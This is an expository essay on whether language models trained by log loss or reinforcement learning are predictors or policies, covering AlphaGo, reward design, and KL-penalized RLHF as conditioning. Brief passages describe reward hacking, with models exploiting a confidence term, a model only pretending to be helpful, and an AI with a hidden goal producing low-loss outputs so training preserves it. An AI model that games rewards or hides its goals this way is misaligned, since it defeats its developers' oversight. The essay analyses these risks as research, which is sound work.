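A developer can sometimes get best guesses without training for them. When there is only one token to choose, greedy decoding from the log-loss model gives A every time. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, study the same conflict for whole sequences, starting from a model whose next-token probabilities are exactly right. Random sampling from this model reproduces the true distribution of sequences. Minimizing the number of errors calls for a deterministic choice, which has infinite log loss if the true distribution is at all random. For long sequences, taking the most likely token at each step can also miss the best sequence, because a likely first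 token may lead only to unlikely continuations.

There are objectives between the two extremes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the expansion

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \dots$$

The first term alone gives the ordinary reward for a correct answer, and all the terms together give log loss. The paper's method has the model attempt each problem several times and averages the gradient over the successful attempts instead of all of them. With more attempts, the objective includes more terms of the series. In the 70/30 corpus, the best probability for A is 1 with one or two terms, about 0.88 with three, about 0.71 with ten, and 0.7 in the limit. A developer can therefore move gradually from rewarding correct guesses to matching the corpus, with no point at which a policy turns into a predictor.

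### AlphaGo's two policy networks

One network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, fits poorly with the rule about supervised training. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a "policy network" trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network took in a board position and gave a probability to every legal move. Training raised the log-probability of the move that the human expert had played, just as pretraining a language model raises the log-probability of the next token in the text.

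On positions held back from training, the network's top choice matched the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time, or 55.7 percent when its input was only the board and the previous moves. The best result from other research groups was 44.4 percent. Its training made it a good predictor of human moves. It was also a policy, as Silver and colleagues called it, and AlphaGo used its probabilities to decide which moves to examine.

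They then copied the network's parameters into a second network and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, they multiplied the log-probability gradient of every move the network had made by +1 if it had won and by −1 if it had lost. This changed all three choices. The network now supplied the moves, the result of the game scored them, and the credit covered the whole game. Without any lookahead, the new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the supervised one and 85 percent against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

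The reinforcement-learning network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo performed better when the supervised network guided its search. AlphaGo chose its moves by simulating many possible continuations, and the network's probabilities influenced which moves it tried first. Silver and colleagues presume that human experts pick a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. This conjecture fits the 70/30 corpus. A network that gives B a probability of 0.3 leads the search to consider B, which is better in some positions, but the search would be unlikely to try B if the network always chose A.

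The researchers trained a third network to estimate who would win from a given position, using supervised learning with squared error on the results of games. When trained on the human games, it memorized the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They therefore had the reinforcement-learned network play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. This changed the errors to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The third network was a predictor in the ordinary sense, but it was trained to predict the outcome of games between two copies of a policy. AlphaGo did better with outcome estimates based on the reinforcement-learned network's play than with estimates based on the supervised network's, although the supervised network was more useful for proposing moves.

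### Reinforcement learning to predict text

Conversely, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the pretraining task of predicting what comes next in a text. At each position, the model writes out some reasoning and then gives its prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where one of the continuation's tokens ends, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts per position, and training favors the successful ones.

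The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Most tokens in such text are easy to guess, so the researchers used a small model to filter out the positions where it was nearly certain of the next token. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Before the new training, this model's most likely token without reasoning was right at 41.60 percent of the test positions in the easiest set and 20.43 percent in the hardest. When it reasoned first, it was right at only 3.31 and 1.41 percent. After the training, it was right at 45.11 and 23.75 percent when it reasoned first.

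Reinforcement learning had thus made a better next-token predictor, in the sense of one that was right more often. But as the 70/30 corpus shows, a reward for matching doesn't train a model to give A and B their correct probabilities, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the model does so. The gains were also measured on mathematical text, with a single starting model.

A comparison in the same paper shows how much the choice of objective can matter when the text is the same. Dong and colleagues trained another copy of the starting model to predict the next token of this text, but with ordinary log loss instead of reinforcement learning. They then tested all three models on questions with checkable answers. The starting model scored 51.2 percent, the copy trained by reinforcement learning 56.3, and the copy trained on log loss 10.7. The last model had probably stopped reasoning before it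 answered, since the solutions in the text don't contain long chains of reasoning.

The reward can even be the log score. In *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a short thought at some point in a document. The reward is the log probability that the model then gives the real next token, minus the log probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without any thought. If the thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is one bit. Averaged over the text, this reward equals the reduction in log loss due to the thought, so a policy that maximizes it produces thoughts that are useful for prediction.

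Hatamizadeh and colleagues use both words for the same parameters. The network is the "thought policy" while it writes a thought and the "predictor" while it scores the next token. Training changes the parameters only through the tokens of the thought, with no ordinary log-loss term. On tests of mathematics and science, the average score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 30.32 to 36.03 with this training, and to 30.85 with ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. These tests measure problem solving, so they don't establish that the model became better at predicting documents in general.

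### Rewards that train probabilities

Rewarding correct guesses drives the model to certainty in the 70/30 corpus, but this is due to that particular reward, not to reinforcement learning in general. A reward can also include a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Examples are log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

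The simplest reward of this kind is correctness minus the probability that the model gave its answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) sets out a short proof that training on it follows the Brier score. Let $p_i$ be the probability of option $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The model samples option $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $p_i\nabla\log p_i$ is simply $\nabla p_i$, so the average update is

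$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\nabla p_i.$$

The Brier score summed over the options is $B = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)^2$. Its gradient is −2 times this update, so on average each step moves along $-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla B$, which lowers the Brier score.

Suppose the model in the 70/30 corpus has become overconfident and gives A a probability of 0.8. A sampled A is right 70 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The average reward for a sampled B is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. Training therefore shifts probability back toward B until A's probability is 0.7, where both averages are zero. Training with log loss settles at the same probability. The model's overall average reward is highest, at 0.02, when A's probability is 0.6, but training does not settle there. As with Wu and colleagues' version of log loss, the reward depends on the model's own probabilities, but each training step treats it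 as fixed.

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, tried both methods on one network, which reads a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. One version learned throughout from a supervised loss, the sum of log loss and the Brier score. The other had supervised training for the first 200 of its 1,000 steps, then learned only from its own sampled answers, with correctness minus stated probability as the reward. On about 10,000 test questions, the supervised version was right 72.0 percent of the time and the reinforcement-learned version 71.7 percent. The reinforcement-learned version had a lower expected calibration error, 0.076 against 0.093, and was also better calibrated in each of three repetitions. However, it was slightly worse at lowering its confidence when a question lacked the evidence needed to answer it. The two sets of probabilities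 alone give little reason to call one network a predictor and the other a policy.

The reason for using reinforcement learning here can be practical. *Narrow Decision Models* considers an office that routes each incoming letter to one department. The office finds out whether it chose the right department, but if it didn't, it never learns which one was right. A reward can still be computed from the outcome of that choice, whereas log loss requires the right answer. When the right answer is known, the paper recommends the supervised loss, which has the same optimum without the sampling noise.

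Models that write out their reasoning have usually settled on an answer by the time they state it, which inflates the probability of the answer's tokens, so their confidence has to be obtained another way. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence after the answer. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score of that confidence. In the 70/30 corpus, a model that answers A with 70 percent confidence receives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. Answering A with complete confidence yields 0.40, and answering B with a well-calibrated 30 percent yields 0.09. The best policy is therefore to always answer A and state 70 percent confidence, so the reply contains both the best answer and the probability of A.

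A 7-billion-parameter base model trained in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, was nearly as accurate as the same model trained on correctness alone (62.1 against 63.0 percent), but its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On six other sets of questions, training on correctness alone raised the error from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. So the damage to calibration that often accompanies reinforcement learning depends at least partly on the reward.

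The scoring rule has to suit the rest of the reward. Damani and colleagues prove that an answer less likely to be right never has a higher expected reward under the Brier score, but it can under log loss. For example, if the best available answer to a hard question has a 30 percent chance of being right, giving it with an accurate confidence has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61, or about −0.31, with log loss in natural units. Writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero gives a reward of 0. They didn't find clear evidence that models exploited this in their own experiments. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which studies a wider family of rewards, reports that models do exploit the confidence term on practical datasets.

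### What a claim about training establishes

Supervised training can produce a policy, as it did with the network AlphaGo used to propose moves, and reinforcement learning can produce predictors, including next-token predictors and models that give calibrated answers. The three choices that determine the gradients describe these cases better than the names "predictor" and "policy" do.

| Training | Source of the scored outputs | Score | Span of one score |
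|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Corpus | Log-probability of the real token | One token |
| AlphaGo, supervised | Expert games | Log-probability of the expert's move | One move |
| AlphaGo, reinforcement | The network's own games | Win or loss | Whole game |
| Dong and colleagues | The model's own attempts | Match with the corpus | Reasoning and prediction |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | The model's own thoughts | Gain in log-probability of the real token | One thought |
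| Gan and colleagues, reinforcement | The model's own choices | Correctness minus stated probability | One choice |
| Damani and colleagues | The model's own replies | Correctness minus Brier score | Whole reply |

Someone who knows all three entries for a model can work out which behavior the training favored. For the 70/30 corpus, they can tell whether training pushed the parameters toward 0.7 or toward 1. The description "trained by reinforcement learning" normally settles only the first entry. The description "trained to predict the next token" settles neither the first nor the second, since it is true of both ordinarily pretrained models and Dong and colleagues' model.

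Even a full row describes only one stage of training. AlphaGo's reinforcement-learned network started from parameters trained to predict experts, Dong and colleagues started from a model that already reasoned, and the network in *SanSi* was first trained for 200 supervised steps. A current chat model has usually been trained with both log loss and rewards, often with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, so both "predictor" and "policy" describe its training. The model may not have reached the optimum of its last objective, because training stops after a limited number of steps and a reward has little effect on outputs that the model hardly ever samples. A chat model might give A a probability of 0.85 because the last stage stopped early, because the penalty kept the model close to the earlier one, or because the demonstrators wrote A 85 percent of the time.

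## Whether reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to conditioning

In RLHF, developers usually penalize the model for moving away from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this KL penalty changes what the training amounts to. With the penalty, the best possible result is the base model conditioned on evidence that comes from the reward. A prompt also conditions a base model, so a chat model might still be a predictor of text, only with more evidence to go on. The argument has five steps:

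1. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and its variety is worth keeping.
2. Training that maximizes expected reward alone pushes all the probability onto the best-scoring texts.
3. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for diverging from the base model.
4. The best distribution under this new objective is the base model's distribution, with each text's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.
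5. Bayes' rule gives the same formula when the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 are mathematical results about the optimum of an objective, and a trained network may or may not resemble that optimum.

### The optimum under the penalty

Let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for a reply $y$, $p(y)$ the probability under the model in training, and $r(y)$ the reward. The objective is

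$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is large when the new model often writes replies that the base model would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), token-level software often estimates the penalty from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token.

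To find the best $p$, combine the two terms under one logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*),$$

$$\text{where}\quad p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on $p$. The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum.

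Suppose there are three possible replies, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, each point of reward multiplies a reply's weight by $e$, or about 2.72. The weights become 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The third reply has the highest reward, but the second is still more likely because its base probability was three times as high. At $\beta = 0.1$, each point multiplies the weight by about 22,000, and the third reply gets over 99.9 percent of the probability.

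| Distribution | Average reward | Divergence from base | $J$ at $\beta = 1$ | $J$ at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum for $\beta = 1$ (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Always the third reply | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if that possibility is true, and then rescales the results to get the posterior. The formula for $p^*$ has the same form, with $p_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. A likelihood can't be greater than 1, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing $p^*$, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor, which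 cancels.

In the example, the observation could be that a program has accepted the reply. The program draws a reply from the base model and keeps it with probability $e^{(r-2)/\beta}$. If it rejects the reply, it draws again. At $\beta = 1$, it keeps the three replies with probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Out of 1,000 draws, it keeps about 81 of the 600 that produce the first reply, 110 of the 300 that produce the second, and all 100 that produce the third. The three replies make up 28, 38 and 34 percent of those it keeps, as in the optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$, it keeps almost nothing except the third reply.

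Rejection sampling gives the posterior without changing the network's parameters. In Korbak and colleagues' view, rejection sampling and training with a KL penalty are two ways to approximate the same target distribution, and developers can choose that target separately from the method.

For some rewards, it is clear what the evidence is. Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $e^r$ is that probability, and $p^*$ is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the base model predicted its corpus perfectly, $p^*$ would be the distribution of inoffensive texts in the corpus. The tuned model would then be a predictor with a definite target, because we could filter new documents by the same standard and score its predictions of them.

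It is harder to say what event a helpfulness score of 7 out of 10 is evidence for. The strength of the evidence also depends on $\beta$. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^r$ raised to the power $1/\beta$, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 has the same effect as conditioning on ten independent acceptances, each with probability $e^r$.

### Collapse without a penalty

Without the KL penalty, the distribution that maximizes reward in the example always gives the third reply. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training sampled every possible text. They cite work on translation, summarization, story generation and code in which maximizing reward made the text less fluent or less varied.

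They also cite generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution without using reinforcement learning and performs about as well as RLHF with the penalty. Because this method works, and reinforcement learning degenerates without the divergence, they credit the divergence with RLHF's success and think "reinforcement learning" is merely a redescription. But conditioning can equally be redescribed as reinforcement learning, since the posterior $p^*$ is also the policy with the highest penalized reward.

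The outcome differs when several replies tie for the best score, as when an automatic checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every distribution over correct answers then has the maximum expected reward. A model that always writes the same correct proof earns the same expected reward as one that writes a thousand different correct proofs. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same result.

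Any penalty above zero breaks the tie, because $p^*$ multiplies the base model's probability for every correct answer by the same factor, which keeps their ratios. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $p^*$ approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on being correct. In his example, the base model gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. This may be the clearest case of conditioning, since the evidence is that the checker accepts the answer. But when $\beta$ is exactly zero, the objective does not favor the filtered model over any other distribution of correct answers.

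Gradient training without a penalty doesn't preserve the ratios either. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the formula for a model with separate parameters for each prompt. If two answers are both correct, the ratio of the likelier one's probability to the other's keeps growing as long as the model still makes mistakes. The model samples the likelier answer more often, so training reinforces it more often.

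### From the optimum to a trained network

Even with the penalty, training may end before reaching $p^*$, and the network may be unable to represent $p^*$ exactly. Dymetman argues that when the network can't represent $p^*$, lowering $\beta$ drives it toward a few correct answers instead of toward the filtered model.

He compares two imperfect distributions over his five answers. One is correct 93 percent of the time, with its correct answers in the same ratios as in the filtered model. The other is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single answer. Their divergences from the base model are about 0.44 and 1.22. If these were the only two options, the objective would favor the concentrated one whenever $\beta$ was below about 0.064, because the 5-point gain in accuracy would then exceed the penalty for the extra divergence.

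The sequence of training steps can also affect the trained model in ways that the formula for the posterior leaves out. If developers train to the optimum at $\beta = 1$, make the result the new reference model, and train again with the same reward, the second optimum is proportional to $p_0 e^{r} \times e^{r}$, or $p_0 e^{2r}$. This is also the optimum of a single round at $\beta = 0.5$. In the example of the three replies, both routes lead to probabilities of about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with lowering $\beta$ on a matching schedule. Resetting worked better, although the optima would have been the same if each round had converged.

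Li and colleagues tested the filtered model in a setting small enough for them to compute every probability. Their transformer has about 100,000 parameters and answers each of 64 multiplication problems with a two-digit string. For each problem, the checker accepts the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Both earn the same reward, so filtering would leave their ratio unchanged. Before training, the accepted wrong answer had 12.8 percent of the two answers' combined probability, averaged over the problems.

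After policy-gradient training on the expected reward, the share was 2.5 percent when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. It was 16.0 percent when all the problems had the same one, though individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. With three times the learning rate, the share in the second case rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

The problems share parameters, so training on one affects the others. If the checker accepts a wrong string on only one problem, training lowers the string's probability on the other 63, which also lowers it on the one where it earns a reward. This doesn't happen to a string that the checker accepts on every problem. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered. The training had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does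 show that ordinary reward training can depart from filtering. The size of the departure depends on the learning rate, which isn't in the formula for $p^*$.

### Every tuned model is a posterior for some reward

The formula for the optimum can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this equation to train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. They assume that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The unknown $\log Z$ cancels in the difference. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is then

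$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right).$$

This is log loss on which of two replies a person chose, and the model doesn't have to generate new replies during training. In the three-reply example, people would choose the third reply over the second 73 percent of the time, since its reward is 1 higher. With enough such comparisons and $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the three replies probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Reinforcement learning with the penalty has the same optimum, so whether that distribution is a posterior doesn't depend on whether the model was trained by supervised learning or reinforcement learning.

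The same equation also makes it much less informative to say that a tuned model is a posterior. Suppose the base model gives three replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bug in the training code leaves the tuned model with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The faulty model is the exact posterior for the reward $r = \beta\log(p/p_0)$, where $p$ is the tuned model's probability for a reply and $p_0$ is the base model's. A program could reproduce the faulty model by drawing replies from the base model and keeping the three with probabilities of 1/48, 1/24 and 1. This works for any tuned model that gives no probability to texts the base model rules out. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so it works for nearly all of them.

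The claim that the tuned model is the base model conditioned on something is therefore almost empty until someone specifies that something independently of the tuned model. It could be the reward that the developers used, in which case the difference in $\log(p/p_0)$ between any two replies to the same prompt should equal their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. It could also be an event with its own meaning, such as a typical reader finding the text inoffensive.

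Even a true posterior for the developers' reward can be a poor predictor of human text. Suppose the base model gives a garbled string a probability of one in a million, and a faulty reward model scores it 20 points above ordinary text. At $\beta = 1$, the string has about 485 times the weight of all ordinary text combined, so the conditioned model almost always outputs it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest making the reward the log of a person's estimate of the probability that the output has some property, or at least keeping the reward within bounds, which limits how far it can shift the base model's probabilities.

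### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

These objections leave an empirical claim about trained models, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. The hypothesis is that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, for example, an agent that optimizes for reward. They consider it "plausible, but uncertain". Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, likewise distinguishes the hypothesis from the weaker claim that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit.

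The hypothesis goes further than the theorem, which is only about outputs. As with the hospital's network, two mechanisms could give the same probabilities on every training prompt and different ones elsewhere. One network might estimate which of the texts that please a rater would occur in its corpus, while the other might work out what will score well and randomize to keep the penalty down. Some people read the formula in the second way, treating the base model as a world of text and the factor $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ as the choices of an agent that is penalized for each departure from that world.

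Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways that RLHF might turn a predictor into an agent. First, a base model needs some machinery for optimization to predict people who pursue goals. When training rewards only helpful replies, the network no longer has to predict everyone else, so gradient descent might repurpose that machinery to choose the network's own outputs. Second, a prompted model gets its condition from the prompt, but a model trained with RLHF must encode the condition in its parameters. A simple goal, together with the ability to work out what earns reward, might take less information to encode. Hubinger and colleagues think a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining text into RLHF, would help preserve the more general ability to predict.

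Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know what they have conditioned the model on. A reward of 1 when a cat is in a camera's view corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there. But a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and developers can't tell from the training scores alone which one they have.

janus accepts the theorem but thought it didn't describe what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in the early years of RLHF. They used very small penalties, or possibly none, and stopped long before the optimum. The tuned models were often almost deterministic, which a base model conditioned on a natural criterion would not be. janus gives 0.001 as the value of $\beta$ in one Anthropic paper, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. At that setting, a difference of only 0.01 in reward multiplies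 the odds between two replies by about 22,000. (The value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

Hubinger and colleagues are less worried about early stopping, because it also keeps the model near its starting point. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which training with an explicit penalty produced a higher training reward than stopping early at the same divergence, but no higher true reward. They infer that the choice between the two methods may not matter much in practice, although they don't believe the formal result holds for early stopping. But a limit on divergence restricts only how far the model moves. In the three-reply example, many distributions have a divergence of 0.30 from the base model, and only one of them is the posterior for $\beta = 1$.

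They do count mode collapse, in which a tuned model produces a few high-reward outputs and rarely produces others that are just as good, as a systematic departure from the theorem's limit. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving too little probability to anything people write. RLHF mainly penalizes it for writing what people wouldn't approve of, so the model can leave out much of what people would write. They suggest this might even make a model safer, since a base model's probability is spread so widely that it can write things no human would.

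### The penalty in reasoning models

Published accounts differ on how common the KL penalty is in current training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as typical of RLHF, with a reference model that has often already been trained on demonstrations. In that case, the prior predicts what demonstrators would write, and conditioning it doesn't restore the base model's predictions of the corpus.

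Developers use the KL penalty less consistently when they train reasoning models with automatic checks. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each sampled reply with others to the same prompt. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes recent methods as commonly using GRPO with a KL penalty, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds KL regularization in most practical policy optimization. But Li and colleagues write that training often has little or no KL term. Dymetman writes that DeepSeek trained R1 using GRPO with the penalty, but that some work from 2025 recommends dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. These accounts cover published methods, and commercial models may use different settings.

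One purpose of the penalty is to stop the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. Developers have less reason to worry about this when an automatic checker supplies the reward, though checkers make mistakes too. If they drop the penalty, the posterior argument no longer applies, because $p_0$ disappears from the objective. The earlier model is still the starting point, but how much of it survives depends on the details of training. In the theoretical analysis of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the variety of outputs keeps falling without a penalty. A penalty preserves some of that variety but lowers training accuracy, which is worthwhile only if the base model was already capable.

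Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee conditioning either. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* notes that reasoning models lose variety even though the penalized optimum gives no incentive to change the ratios among correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective. The penalty counteracts this pressure without removing its source, and must be carefully tuned to do so.

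Results on repeated attempts give stronger evidence against exact conditioning. If a base model solves a problem with probability $a$ on each attempt, conditioning with a pass/fail reward changes this to

$$\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{a\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - a},$$

which is higher than $a$ whenever $a$ is between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, a 5 percent chance becomes 28 percent. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts must rise too, and so must the average over any set of problems. But Dymetman cites several studies in which reasoning models did better than their base models on a single attempt and sometimes worse over many attempts. On some of the problems, then, these models must have become less likely to succeed on each attempt, which can't happen if training only conditions the base model on being correct.

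Developers can also train toward the filtered model directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the divergence that reinforcement learning minimizes, and considers the filtered model a sound target. Its method can use a family of divergences. Near one end of the family, the trained models match or exceed those from reinforcement learning. Toward the other end, they keep much more variety and are still more accurate than the base model. Most of the evidence comes from one base model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. What counts as passing the checker does not depend on the trained model, so researchers can test the claim that the trained model is its base model conditioned on correctness.

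## From how a network was trained to what it is

Developers know far more about how they trained a model than about how it works, so people often use the training to decide what the model is. They infer that a model trained to predict text is a text predictor, and that one trained on a reward is a reward seeker. The strength of this inference depends on what the noun means. "Text predictor" can mean that the network's probabilities score well on new text. Training is good evidence for that, and researchers can check it by measuring log loss on documents the network hasn't read. But the phrase can also mean that the network works by estimating what a writer would put next, or that it aims at accurate predictions and would act to bring them about. A network with low log loss could fit any of these descriptions.

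### Optimized for and optimizing

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He responded to the criticism, among others, that RLHF is less safe than imitating people or conditioning a base model. He thought this was probably false for equally useful models, but he was unsure. In the comments, one reader complained that nobody knows what an instruction-tuned model optimizes for, whereas we know almost exactly what a base model was optimized for, namely next-token prediction. Another commenter replied that we know what both models were optimized for (log loss for the base model and an estimate of the reward for the tuned one), but not what either is optimizing.

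A network is optimized for a quantity if training adjusted its parameters to improve that quantity. It is optimizing a quantity if, when it runs, it compares options and chooses among them by that quantity. The training code shows what the network was optimized for, but finding out what it is optimizing, if anything, requires examining its computation. The complaint compared what the base model was optimized for with what the tuned model is optimizing, which made the base model look better understood than it was.

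Hubinger and other colleagues drew this distinction earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to keep the water in. A trained network might likewise do well on its training objective without optimizing anything. Or it might run its own search, with an objective that could differ from the training objective.

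Turner makes the same point about reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the policy-gradient formula, the reward is a number that multiplies the gradient after the network has produced its output. The network doesn't normally read this number, and nothing in the formula requires it to represent reward or try to get more of it. Suppose a model answers "408" when asked for 17 × 24 and receives a reward of 1. It may have remembered the answer, multiplied the numbers, or worked out what the grader would accept. The update tends to strengthen whichever computation produced the answer. Turner's argument allows that a network could pursue reward, but the fact that it was trained with reward isn't enough to show that it does.

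Log loss also enters only through the update, so a network trained on it need not have low loss as a goal. The commenter adds that an AI with some other ambitious goal might produce low-loss outputs as a means to that goal. Gradient descent would then preserve that AI, because its outputs score well.

The reader responded that the two cases still differ. A base model learns from a vast amount of text, so it is probably good at predicting text. Preference training uses far less data, from biased raters, so the model is more likely to learn something its developers didn't intend. This is a reasonable argument for having more confidence in a base model's forecasts than in a tuned model's values. However, it doesn't show that the base model aims to forecast accurately, since a network can predict well on billions of documents without having any goal.

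### Later training and levels of optimization

Piper's essay in The Argument bases its case on the training that follows next-token prediction. She installed the base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, asked it who was president in 1880, and told it to answer in iambic pentameter. The model treated the instruction as more text to continue. Chatbots follow such instructions because developers trained them to, and then used reinforcement learning to favor answers that are accurate and satisfy users. She concludes that next-token prediction was only the first step in making them.

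A reader of Piper's article objects that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argues that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions and that almost all the information was already in the base model. The reader is right that the output is still a distribution over next tokens, but that is true of any language model and any policy derived from one. Piper is also right that developers have since trained the model toward something other than the original corpus.

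She also asks a chatbot for grammatical text that is very surprising in its context, and it produces some. She argues from this that prediction is an ability the model can use, even in reverse, and not what the model is. This argument is weaker, because a good base model could do the same. After a heading for a list of surprising sentences, such sentences would be the likely continuation.

Piper considers it far more accurate to describe chatbots as machines for interpreting text and identifying the response their creators would most approve of. This description relies on the same inference from how a network was trained to what it is, with approval in place of prediction. Reinforcement learning did select for approved responses, but the network might produce them by estimating approval, imitating helpful experts, or simply working out the answer.

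Alexander replies to the same debate in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by distinguishing the processes that shape a mind from what they produce. He sets out parallel levels for people and AI:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which selects for reproduction | Companies, which design for profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sense-datum | Predicting the next token |
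| What learning produces | Models of the world, and procedures such as carrying the one | Probably much the same |
| Physical or numerical detail | Patterns of neural activity | Patterns of numerical activity |

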